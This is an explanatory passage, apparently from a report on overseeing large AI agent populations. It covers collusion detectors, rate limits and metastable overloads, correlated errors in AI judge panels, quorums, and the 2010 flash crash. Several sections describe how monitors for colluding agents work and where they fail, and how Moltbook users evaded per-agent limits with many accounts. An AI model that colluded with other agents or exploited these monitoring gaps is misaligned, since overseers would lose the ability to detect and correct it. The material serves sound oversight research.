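Comparing each agent with its own past can't show whether agents are secretly working together. AgentCity checks for this separately. Agents vote by ranking proposals, and the system flags agents whose rankings are too similar. Ruan and Zhang expect this check to find a bloc of five agents with identical rankings among 100 voters, even with only five proposals to rank.

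A check that flags identical votes depends on the number of agents. Five proposals can be ranked in 120 ways. If 100 agents ranked them at random, fewer than one agent on average would choose any particular ranking, so five identical votes would be suspicious. With 1,000 agents, about eight would choose each ranking by chance, and a bloc of five would not stand out. Ranking 20 proposals would avoid this problem because there are so many possible rankings that agents would almost never match by chance, but copies of one model may well still agree for innocent reasons.

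Other group-level checks look at results. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends monitoring prices, bids and resource use for suspiciously stable patterns, and checking messages for hidden signals. Such patterns can exist even when each agent's behaviour looks ordinary.

*Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that compares groups of agents and shows a human reviewer which actions are unusually common in one of them. Nobody has to specify the misbehaviour in advance. Comparing groups also removes much of the correlation problem. If a busy Monday affects two groups equally, its effect cancels out when the detector subtracts one average from the other. The variance of the difference between two groups of n agents is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, without the fixed ρ term that limits an alarm on the overall average. With two groups of 5,000 agents and a correlation of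 0.01, a three-sigma alarm could detect a difference of 0.6 files an hour, while an alarm on the overall average needs a shift of 3 files. The comparison can't detect a change that affects both groups equally, so it works best when an operator gives an update to only one of them.

Network-based detectors represent who communicates with whom as a graph, with agents as nodes and messages as links. *SentinelAgent* (2025) proposes looking for anomalies in single agents, links and whole paths, since an attack may involve several agents. In *G-Safeguard* (2025), a neural network learns to recognise attackers from the agents' messages and connections. On a set of school maths problems, attackers had little effect on groups that used it. It also worked with language models and network shapes absent from its training data. In some tests, it identified attackers more accurately in groups running on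 Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Haiku than in those running on GPT-4o-mini.

Unlike G-Safeguard, which needs labelled examples of attacks, the detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) learns only from the message graphs of groups not under attack. It gives each agent an anomaly score. This could help it detect new kinds of attack, but it also relies on a baseline from a particular population. An agent that contacts 50 others may be unusual in a small network and ordinary in a large one. Success on a new network shape is encouraging but doesn't show that a detector would work with a thousand times as many agents.

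A graph may also help an auditor less than expected. *EAIR* (2026) tested an AI auditor on 100 records of agents at work in which the researchers had planted risks. The auditor had either a detailed graph of the interactions, a bare graph of who had contacted whom and when, or no graph. It made 567 graph queries when it had the bare graph, but it found the planted risks in all three conditions. An auditor that can search the complete records may not need a graph. With thousands of agents, reading enough of the records would be much harder, so a graph might be more useful for deciding where to look.

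All these methods require someone who can see enough of the population. A company can monitor its own agents, and a platform can monitor those that communicate through it. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from many organisations interact on the open internet, no platform sits between them and nobody has this view by default. Organisations could share data voluntarily, or estimate what the whole population is doing from the part they can see. Reid and colleagues consider such methods early-stage, and it is not settled what kind of institution would run them.

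## Why do per-agent rate limits fail to cap the total?

Many online services limit each user with a token bucket. The bucket fills with permits at a fixed rate, up to a maximum, and each request spends one. The service refuses requests from an agent whose bucket is empty. (Engineers call the permits tokens, but they have nothing to do with the tokens that language models read and write.)

If a bucket fills at r permits a minute and holds at most b, an agent can send at most b + rt requests in t minutes. Saved permits allow for uneven work, since an agent may need thirty requests in a few seconds and then none while it reasons. N agents, each with its own bucket, can together send up to N(b + rt) requests in the same time.

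Suppose each agent gets 100 request permits a minute, and their shared service can handle 50,000 requests a minute. Ignoring saved permits, ten agents can send at most 1,000 requests a minute, while 10,000 agents can send a million. The per-agent limit alone therefore protects the service only up to 500 agents.

The operator could divide the capacity equally and allow each of the 10,000 agents five requests a minute. This keeps the total within capacity but can leave much of it unused. If only 500 agents have work to do, they can make just 2,500 of the 50,000 available requests, leaving 95 per cent of the capacity idle. Operators therefore have good reason to set limits that add up to more than the service can handle and rely on agents being busy at different times.

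This works well if the agents act independently. If they average four requests a minute each, the total averages 40,000 a minute, and chance typically moves it by only about 200 (the square root of 40,000), so it would practically never reach 50,000. The risk is that something makes the agents act together.

### Agents that wake together

Agents accumulate unused permits while idle. If each agent's bucket holds 100 permits and 10,000 agents start work at the same moment after a quiet minute, they can send a million requests at once and another million over the next minute. The service would need 20 minutes to process the first million. Ten agents could send only 2,000 requests in that minute, which the service would handle easily.

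Agents can overload a service without coming near their individual limits if they all send requests at once. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, recommended in its instructions that agents check the site every four hours or more. Suppose 10,000 agents each make 20 requests per check. Spread evenly over four hours, that is about 830 requests a minute. If all the checks fall in the same minute, the service receives 200,000 requests in that minute, four times what the example service can handle, although each agent has used only a fifth of its allowance.

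Timers can go off together because people set them to the same hour, or because an outage has made every agent overdue. Charapko (2024) describes a case from ordinary software in which a database worked well until a daily timer went off on all active clients at once. Each client ran one resource-intensive operation, and the database stopped working.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

Retrying a failed request is usually sensible. If one request in a hundred fails by chance, a single retry reduces the failures to one in 10,000. But when requests fail because the service is overloaded, retries add to the overload.

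Suppose the queue grows so long that agents give up waiting and resend their requests. The service still processes the abandoned requests. With at most two retries per request, 40,000 requests a minute can become 120,000, but the service can handle only 50,000. The queue stays long, almost every attempt fails, and the overload continues after its original cause is gone.

Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). Brooker (2021) thought that they overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering and operations research already knew such problems well. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, worked out when a service is safe from it. Let C be the normal capacity, and let w be the most by which retries and similar effects can multiply the load. The service always recovers once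 the original disturbance ends if its normal load is below C/w. (If overload also reduces the capacity, w has to include that loss.)

With two retries, w is 3, so the example service is safe below about 16,700 requests a minute. This is how it looks for different populations, at four requests per agent per minute:

| Agents | Normal requests a minute | If every request is retried twice | Most the per-agent limit allows |
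|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 120 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 50,000 |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 48,000 | 400,000 |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 120,000 | 1,000,000 |

With 5,000 agents, the service uses only 40 per cent of its capacity and looks healthy, but a disturbance that is big enough and lasts long enough could push it into an overload that doesn't end by itself. Huang and colleagues point out that no level of load is safe if agents can retry without limit. A per-agent limit does restrict retries. An agent that normally sends four requests a minute can send at most 100, so w is 25 and the service is safe up to 2,000 normal requests a minute. That is the traffic of 500 agents, the same number as before.

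Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one from inside Twitter. Some of the reports were too vague for a firm diagnosis. Retries kept more than half of the failures going, and outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours. In one case, a database cluster running at 10 to 30 per cent of its capacity recovered by itself, as expected from the formula.

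The Twitter failure began with a planned load test on a busy day. Longer queues took up memory, so the software spent more time freeing it, which slowed the work and made the queues longer still. Counting retries would therefore not have been enough to predict the failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulations and emulated services to predict when a particular service is vulnerable.

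### Amazon's outage of October 2025

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had several of these features, although it involved servers rather than AI agents. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. Two copies of a program that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database, interfered with each other. One was running late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set because it was out of date. This left no addresses, so nothing could make a new connection to the database in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

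Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the trouble had already spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A management program in EC2 holds a lease on each physical server and checks the server every few minutes. The checks rely on DynamoDB, so leases had been running out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program began to renew the leases, but there were so many that the attempts timed out. More attempts then joined the queue, leading to a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

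The engineers had no established procedure for recovering. At 4:14 a.m. they restricted incoming work and began restarting some of the program's machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the original fault had ended. AWS doesn't call the failure metastable, but its description closely fits the term. A few servers could probably have renewed their leases without trouble, so a small test would not have revealed the problem. AWS says it is adding tests of this recovery process to its existing large-scale tests.

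The recovery then caused a second problem. EC2 had a backlog of network settings to send out, so new servers started before their connections worked. Automatic health checks on these servers alternated between failing and passing, even where the equipment was healthy, so the system kept removing equipment from service and bringing it back. The extra work slowed the health-check system, which triggered automatic failover away from whole data-centre zones and removed more capacity. Engineers disabled this failover at 9:36 a.m. so that all the healthy equipment could return to service. EC2 fully recovered at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the database addresses were restored.

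A health check counts as an oversight rule here, and it was designed for individual failures. Removing one faulty machine makes sense if the others can take over its work. But if hundreds fail the check for a shared reason, the same rule removes capacity just when the service needs it. AWS plans to add what amounts to a rate limit on this safeguard by capping how much capacity one load balancer (a system that distributes requests among servers) can remove.

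### More accounts, more permits

A per-agent limit also depends on what counts as one agent, because anyone who opens a second account gets a second allowance. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied this problem in computer networks that protect themselves by relying on several participants instead of one. The protection fails if one participant can pose as many. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, this is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. For example, a puzzle that takes an hour of computing would stop people from holding two identities only if everyone had similar computers and had to solve it at the same time.

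Moltbook's instructions allowed each agent 100 requests a minute, 10 posts an hour and 50 comments an hour. Each account on the social network X was supposed to have only one agent, which its human owner verified by posting a message there. The security company Wiz examined the site's database, which it had found open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could have registered millions more with a simple script, because the site did not limit registrations.

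The average may not describe a typical owner. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20000 emails* reports that a demonstration of the missing limit created more than 400,000 accounts. If the 1.5 million registered agents include these accounts, one script made over a quarter of them. Most registered agents were also inactive. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000, around 12 per cent, had posted or commented.

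Still, the stated limits could do little to restrict the total. An owner with 88 agents could send 8,800 requests a minute and write 4,400 comments an hour without breaking a per-agent rule. All 1.5 million agents together could send 150 million requests a minute.

It is unclear how strictly Moltbook enforced even these limits. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) describes a working limit of about 100 requests a minute, based on data collected from January to March. But Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, says nothing stopped one operator from posting thousands of times a minute. The comment counts support Li. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32 per cent of the total at that point, and nearly all of those with readable timestamps date from 5 February. The busiest account wrote 46,074, but a limit of 50 an hour would allow only 1,200 a day.

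Li concludes from the timing that one person probably controlled all four accounts. When several of them commented on the same post, the gap between comments was typically 12 seconds. But the texts were more varied than usual, which could mean several operators or deliberately varied prompts. The four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5 per cent after the platform intervened. Enforcing the hourly limit would have stopped these accounts, but a determined operator could have used 110 accounts to write as many comments in a day without breaking the limit.

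Moltbook later made agents solve a disguised arithmetic problem before a post or comment appeared. Under the instructions reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent has five minutes to answer, and ten failures lead to suspension. The test may keep out simple scripts, but it does little to limit how many accounts one person runs, because one language model can solve the problems for a hundred accounts in turn. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people got past the platform's checks on agents and ran high-volume spam.

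### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is a shared cap, a single bucket of 50,000 permits a minute for all agents. The cap has to be a fixed number based on what the service can handle. A cap set as a share of current traffic would rise with the traffic. In the 2010 flash crash, a selling program similarly sold faster as trading volume rose, because its pace was tied to that volume.

A shared cap protects the service, but it lets heavy users crowd out the others. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 agents get stuck in a loop and send 5,000 requests a minute each, while the rest send their usual four. The total is 539,600 requests a minute. If the service accepts requests at random up to the cap, only about 9 per cent get through, and the 100 faulty agents take almost 93 per cent of the capacity. Keeping the per-agent limit of 100 alongside the cap reduces the total to 49,600, so every remaining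 request fits.

With 1,000 faulty agents, the two limits are no longer enough. Even if each faulty agent is held to 100 requests, the total is 136,000, and about 63 per cent of all requests fail. The service can divide its capacity more fairly by accepting small demands in full and splitting the rest equally among the other agents. The 9,000 ordinary agents then get all 36,000 of their requests, and the faulty ones get 14 each. This takes more bookkeeping, and it rewards people who open more accounts, since each account receives its own share.

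Load shedding means refusing or dropping work so that the rest can finish. Operators used it in more than 55 per cent of the failures that Huang and colleagues examined. Load shedding works best early. If the example service refuses excess requests before doing any work on them, it can still complete 50,000 a minute. Since the agents need only 40,000, the backlog clears. Once requests are timing out in the queue, cutting the load to just below capacity may not be enough. To be sure of recovery, the operator has to cut it below 16,700 requests a minute, which means turning away about 58 per cent of normal traffic for a while.

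During Amazon's recovery, many customer requests for new servers failed for hours because of restrictions engineers had introduced to protect the system. AWS also held back background jobs in another service so that requests with someone waiting for an answer could go first. It now plans to tighten one of its limits as the queue of waiting work grows.

Random delays can spread out a peak in requests. If the 10,000 agents that wake together each wait a random time of up to ten minutes, their 200,000 requests arrive at about 20,000 a minute, well within capacity. The average wait is five minutes, which matters little for checking a social network but could matter a lot for stopping a fraudulent payment. The necessary delay also grows with the number of agents, so 100,000 agents would need delays of up to 100 minutes to keep the same request rate. Retries need random delays too, because agents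 that failed together will retry together if they all wait the same time, however long it is. Random delays cannot help when steady demand is above capacity.

Charging for each request discourages waste and removes the advantage of extra accounts, because splitting the same traffic across 88 accounts costs as much as sending it from one. But it favours owners with more money, whose unimportant requests may displace other people's urgent ones. Unless the price adjusts automatically, the operator also has to reset it as the number of agents grows.

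If a service can verify who owns each agent, it can set one rate limit per owner instead of one per agent. When Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, it described the site's registry as one where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*. With 17,000 owners each limited to 100 requests a minute, the maximum total would fall from 150 million requests a minute to 1.7 million. That is still 34 times what the example service can handle, so identity checks cannot replace a shared cap. Identity checks also require an authority that people trust with their details, and owners may lend or sell verified accounts.

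Some services instead set limits per internet address, which requires no proof of identity. *Rate Limits*, from the social network Bluesky, describes caps of 100 new accounts and 3,000 requests per address every five minutes. The account cap would have slowed mass registration on Moltbook, but it still allows 28,800 new accounts a day from one address. The request cap can heavily restrict legitimate users, because a company's 10,000 agents running from one address would share 600 requests a minute.

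Agents can start other agents to work on parts of a task, and if each new agent gets its own bucket, an agent can exceed its limit by delegating. A ceiling on sub-agents per agent is meant to limit this unplanned growth, but like the rate limit, it restricts each agent and not the total. With a ceiling of ten and three levels of delegation, one agent becomes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000, or 1,111. Ten such agents would produce a population of 11,110 with more than a million permits a minute.

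A ceiling on the whole task works better, as does making sub-agents share the bucket of the agent that started them. With a shared bucket of 100 permits a minute, the 1,111 agents would get one request each about every 11 minutes, so delegating would no longer increase their total traffic, but parallel work would be slower. A ceiling of 500 agents would keep the example service safe even if every agent used its full allowance, but it would have ruled out OpenAI's run of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

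An organisation can cap the total only for agents it governs. If one of them delegates work to another company's agent, and that agent starts sub-agents, neither company may be able to count the whole group.

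## Do more AI voters make a check more reliable?

Alarms, anomaly detectors and rate limits all get harder to run as the number of agents grows, but voting is supposed to get more reliable. If three of five agents have to approve a payment, one agent's mistake is not enough to release a fraudulent payment, and a larger panel should be safer still.

The expectation that more voters make a check more reliable rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and each member has the same probability, above one half, of being right. If the members err independently, the majority is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that independence here means the voters neither influence one another nor respond to any common outside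 factor.

If each voter is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the chance that all three or exactly two are right. When each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. With 11 voters this rises to 92 per cent, and with 101 to more than 99.99 per cent. The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each is right less than half the time. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right only 25 per cent of the time.

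Independence also determines how much a particular result should convince anyone. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d].

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. Their majority is right 93.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 84.5 per cent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. For advisers of a given accuracy, the reliability of a vote depends on the margin, not the size of the group, so a vote of 501 to 499 is also right 84.5 per cent of the time. A vote of 9 to 0 would be right 99.95 per cent of the time.

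### What correlation does to a majority

Copies of one model do not err independently. The variance formula used for anomaly detectors also gives the effective number of voters, which is how many independent voters would produce an average vote that varies just as much:

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

When the correlation between voters (ρ) is 0.2, ten voters provide as much information as 3.6 independent ones, a hundred as much as 4.8, and a thousand as much as about 5. The equivalent number of independent voters can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 in this case, however many voters are added.

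The effective number describes variance and does not exactly determine accuracy. If five independent voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 84 per cent of the time. A thousand voters with a correlation of 0.2 can do much better or much worse than that. Suppose that they all give the same answer in a fifth of cases, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and vote independently in the rest. Their majority is then right in 94 per cent of cases. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of cases are hard, and that each voter is right 39 per cent of the time on those and 83 per cent on the rest. Individual accuracy is still 70 per cent and the correlation is still about 0.2, but the majority gets nearly every hard case wrong, so it is right only 70 per cent of the time, no more often than a single voter. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies three language models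 that predict share prices, explains that correlations between pairs of voters are not enough to determine how often even a majority of three is right, because that also depends on how often all three are right together.

With hard cases in the mix, accuracy can rise at first and then fall:

| Voters | Majority right, independent voters | Majority right, 30% of cases hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
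| 3 | 78% | 75% |
| 7 | 87% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 76% |
| 31 | 99% | 73% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 70% |

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this rise and fall in experiments with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. They had it answer multiple-choice questions repeatedly and took the most common answer. Extra votes helped on questions where the right answer was the model's most likely one and hurt on the others. For questions with two options, they worked out the best number of votes. If a share α of the questions is easy, and each vote is right with probability p₁ on easy questions and p₂ on hard ones, it is

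2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

The numbers in the example above give 7.4, in line with the peak at seven voters in the table.

In a follow-up, *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) gave two small models 198 graduate-level science questions and compared a vote of 64 answers with a single answer. Voting lowered the chance of a correct result on 57 per cent of questions for one model and 66 per cent for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34 to 37 per cent for the first model and from 27 to 31 per cent for the second, because voting greatly improved the chance of a correct result on a few questions. Both models were usually wrong on this test, so voting should do less harm on easier work. But an operator who tracked only the average would see a small improvement, miss the harm on most questions, and might add more voters.

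If every copy makes the same error on 2 per cent of cases, no number of votes can push accuracy above 98 per cent. Votes among different models have a similar limit. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, so no vote among them could be right on more than 94.8 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models implied a shared failure rate of only about 2 per cent. Seventeen is a small count, and the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent, but even 3 per cent is above that estimate.

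### How alike are language models' errors?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether using models from several companies produces independent votes. They took the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. Accurate models often agree because they are right, so for the leaderboards the researchers measured agreement only on questions that both models in a pair had got wrong.

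On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

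Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also make good models appear to share errors. But a tempting wrong answer makes a majority vote just as unreliable, whatever made it tempting.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

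(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, then scored how similar each model's mistakes were to those of models from other developers in the same band. Independent models score 0, and higher scores mean more similar mistakes. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and its cause is still unclear.

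The same researchers had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers but 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41). A company that has copies of one model check one another's work should expect at least as much leniency.

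Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured repeated runs of the same model directly. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions were correct. They modeled each vote as depending on a hidden score that voters partly share. The hidden scores of runs of one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority vote of three runs was hardly better than one run. The correlation was about 0.6 between openly available models from different families.

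These figures are not interchangeable with the ρ in the effective number, because correlations between hidden scores are usually higher than correlations between the resulting errors. Li and Hai give a separate formula for the error rate of an unlimited majority:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between hidden scores and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With p at 70 per cent and ρ at 0.6, even an infinite panel would be right only about 75 per cent of the time.

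Repeated runs on the same prompt probably give more similar answers than agents that gather their own information. Still, *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a study of models that predict the outcome of product experiments, finds that 16 votes from one model are worth only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Human errors are also correlated, but apparently less so. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

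### False consensus among AI judges

Adding AI voters can do little to make a check more reliable if the voters tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the most common answer among 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

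All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of these. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so disagreeing with the human majority is not always a clear mistake. But even on the pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine votes were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their effective number was 1.4, meaning that the three votes were worth only 1.4 independent ones. On the same examples, ten votes from five small open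 models, each asked in two different ways, had an effective number of 3.75. But the strong models' majority vote was right 93 per cent of the time and the small models' only 60 per cent, with ties counted as wrong. Choosing a panel by effective number alone would have meant choosing the much less accurate one.

For oversight, the most dangerous shared error is approving something harmful. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) took true statements, changed a number or a name in each, and asked three fairly small models whether the result was true. Among the altered statements that a stronger model could recognise as false, the three models unanimously accepted 16 per cent of those with a changed number, 3 times the rate expected from independent errors. For changed names, they unanimously accepted 3 per cent, 18 times the expected rate. Many review systems send a case to a person only when the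 AI judges disagree, so they would have let all of these statements through.

### Quorums in a large population

Some rules stop a whole system when enough agents report a problem. AgentCity's limit of three freezes per mission works similarly. Suppose each agent wrongly flags a problem in 1 per cent of checks, independently of the others, and three flags stop the system. With ten agents, this rule stops the system by mistake about once in 9,000 checks. With 1,000 agents, it does so in 99.7 per cent of checks, because the average check produces ten false flags.

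The operator could instead keep the proportion and require flags from 30 per cent of agents, or 300 of the 1,000. False stops would almost disappear. But if only 20 agents work with the files where the harm is visible, they and the ten or so agents that raise false flags would produce only about 30 flags, so the system would never react.

A workable quorum lies between the two:

| Flags needed among 1,000 agents | False stops | Stops when 20 agents see and flag the harm |
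|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.7% of checks | always |
| 24 | about 1 check in 9,000 | about 99% of the time |
| 300 | practically never | practically never |

The quorum has to exceed the average number of false flags, Np, by a few standard deviations. The average grows in proportion to N, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so the share of agents needed for a quorum falls as the population grows. To keep false stops at one in 9,000, the operator needs a quorum of 30 per cent for ten agents, 2.4 per cent for 1,000 and about 1.4 per cent for 10,000.

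This calculation fails if the false flags are correlated. With a correlation of 0.01 and the beta-binomial distribution used earlier for agents' mistakes, a quorum of 24 would wrongly stop the 1,000 agents in about one check in ten. With ten agents, the same correlation would raise false stops only from one in 9,000 checks to one in 1,700.

Li and Hai chose quorums for panels that approve or reject something, using measured correlations, how often each model approves good and bad cases, and the cost of each kind of mistake. If approving a fraudulent payment costs much more than delaying a genuine one, the panel should require more approvals. On cases not used for the estimates, their quorums lowered the total cost of mistakes by 16 per cent compared with a simple majority. More than four fifths of this improvement came from considering costs, and the rest from modelling correlation. Their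 panels had at most nine members, so the result gives little guidance for a population of thousands.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

Computer scientists have a stricter theory of voting for networks in which some members may be dishonest. A Byzantine fault is any failure, including lying or telling different members different things. A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f such faults, so four members can tolerate one and 1,000 can tolerate 333.

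The bound comes from counting overlaps. The group has to be able to decide after hearing from N − f members, because the f faulty ones may never reply. But the members who haven't replied may be honest and slow, so all f faulty members could be among those heard. Any two sets of N − f members share at least N − 2f members. To prevent the two sets from approving conflicting decisions, at least one of these shared members must be honest. This requires N − 2f to be greater than f, so N must be at least 3f + 1.

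*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that the classical theory's guarantees depend on a limit to the number of faulty members, not on statistical independence. *SoK* (2026), a review of systems in which AI agents trade with one another, adds that the faulty members may even coordinate. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) is therefore not quite right to describe the theory as assuming that members fail independently.

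There is less reason to expect the limit to hold when the agents share a model. If 1,000 agents each failed independently in 1 per cent of cases, the chance of more than 333 failing together would be negligible. But if they are copies of one model, an input that fools one of them may fool all 1,000, far more than the tolerance of 333. Adding copies raises the tolerance, but it raises the number of agents fooled by such an input even faster. The limit can also fail if one participant uses many fake identities, as some of Moltbook's users apparently did.

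An operator could apply the bound to models instead of agents. To survive the failure of one whole model, the 1,000 agents would have to run on at least four models, with no more than 333 agents on any of them. But *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* warns that different models can still fail together if they rely on the same corrupted document or faulty tool. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites experiments on N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that their bugs will differ. The experiments showed that separately written programs could not be assumed to fail independently. The theory also ensures only that honest members reach the same decision, which can still be wrong.

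### Making extra votes worth having

Voting does help with errors that differ between agents, such as one agent's slip in a long calculation. It also protects against an attacker who has taken over a single agent, since one vote out of five cannot release the payment.

Mixing models also protects against some errors that copies would share. Josef Chen found that when the models were equally good, a group with less correlated errors did better than repeated answers from similar ones. But combinations rarely beat the best single model. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six strong ones, which doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent on one set of examples and from 67 to 71 per cent on a safety set. On the first set, however, GPT, Claude and Grok did better by themselves, at 93.3 per cent. Adding a weaker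 model helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

Weighting the votes has achieved less. Kohli tried several methods, including giving more weight to accurate judges, and the best stable result closed only 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Hossain and colleagues tested a method that favours decisions with support from outside a group of judges known to share a bias. When they created shared failures, the decisions it selected were 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than those with the largest majorities. The method made the selection slightly worse when errors were only weakly shared, and weights cannot help when every voter is wrong.

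Giving judges separate evidence has worked best so far. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three judges a trusted reference for each statement, the judges no longer unanimously accepted any of the altered statements. They also unanimously accepted none of 190 false scientific claims, down from ten. The quality of the evidence matters, though. When passages from a basic search program replaced the trusted references, the panel accepted about 2 per cent of the false scientific claims, down from 21 per cent, but it also accepted only about a third of the true ones, down from 60 per cent.

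A check based on separate evidence requires more than a vote among the agents. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) focuses on the decisions that one extra ballot can change, which are very few among 1,000 copies of a model. To approve a payment, the operator could require both a majority of the agents and a match with the supplier's own records. Suppose a shared error makes the agents approve 5 per cent of fraudulent payments, and the record check misses one in five. If the two fail independently, only 1 per cent of fraudulent payments get through, although the record check will also delay some genuine ones. Adding another thousand copies with the same error instead of the record check would leave the figure at 5 per cent.

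## Which market safeguards failed as trading was automated?

Financial markets had large numbers of automated traders long before anyone ran thousands of AI agents. Trading programs are much simpler than agents, but they too act faster than people can follow, react to one another, and work under limits, alarms and pauses set for calmer conditions. Some of these safeguards failed badly, and because markets record every trade, investigators could work out in detail what happened.

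### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell nearly 1,000 points and briefly lost $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m. New York time. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and released their main findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

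The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time, according to the regulators' description quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*.

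### A limit tied to volume

The 9 per cent target was a kind of rate limit. Large sellers often tie their sales to volume because a busy market can usually absorb more contracts without a big change in price. This works only if volume is a fair measure of how many people want to buy.

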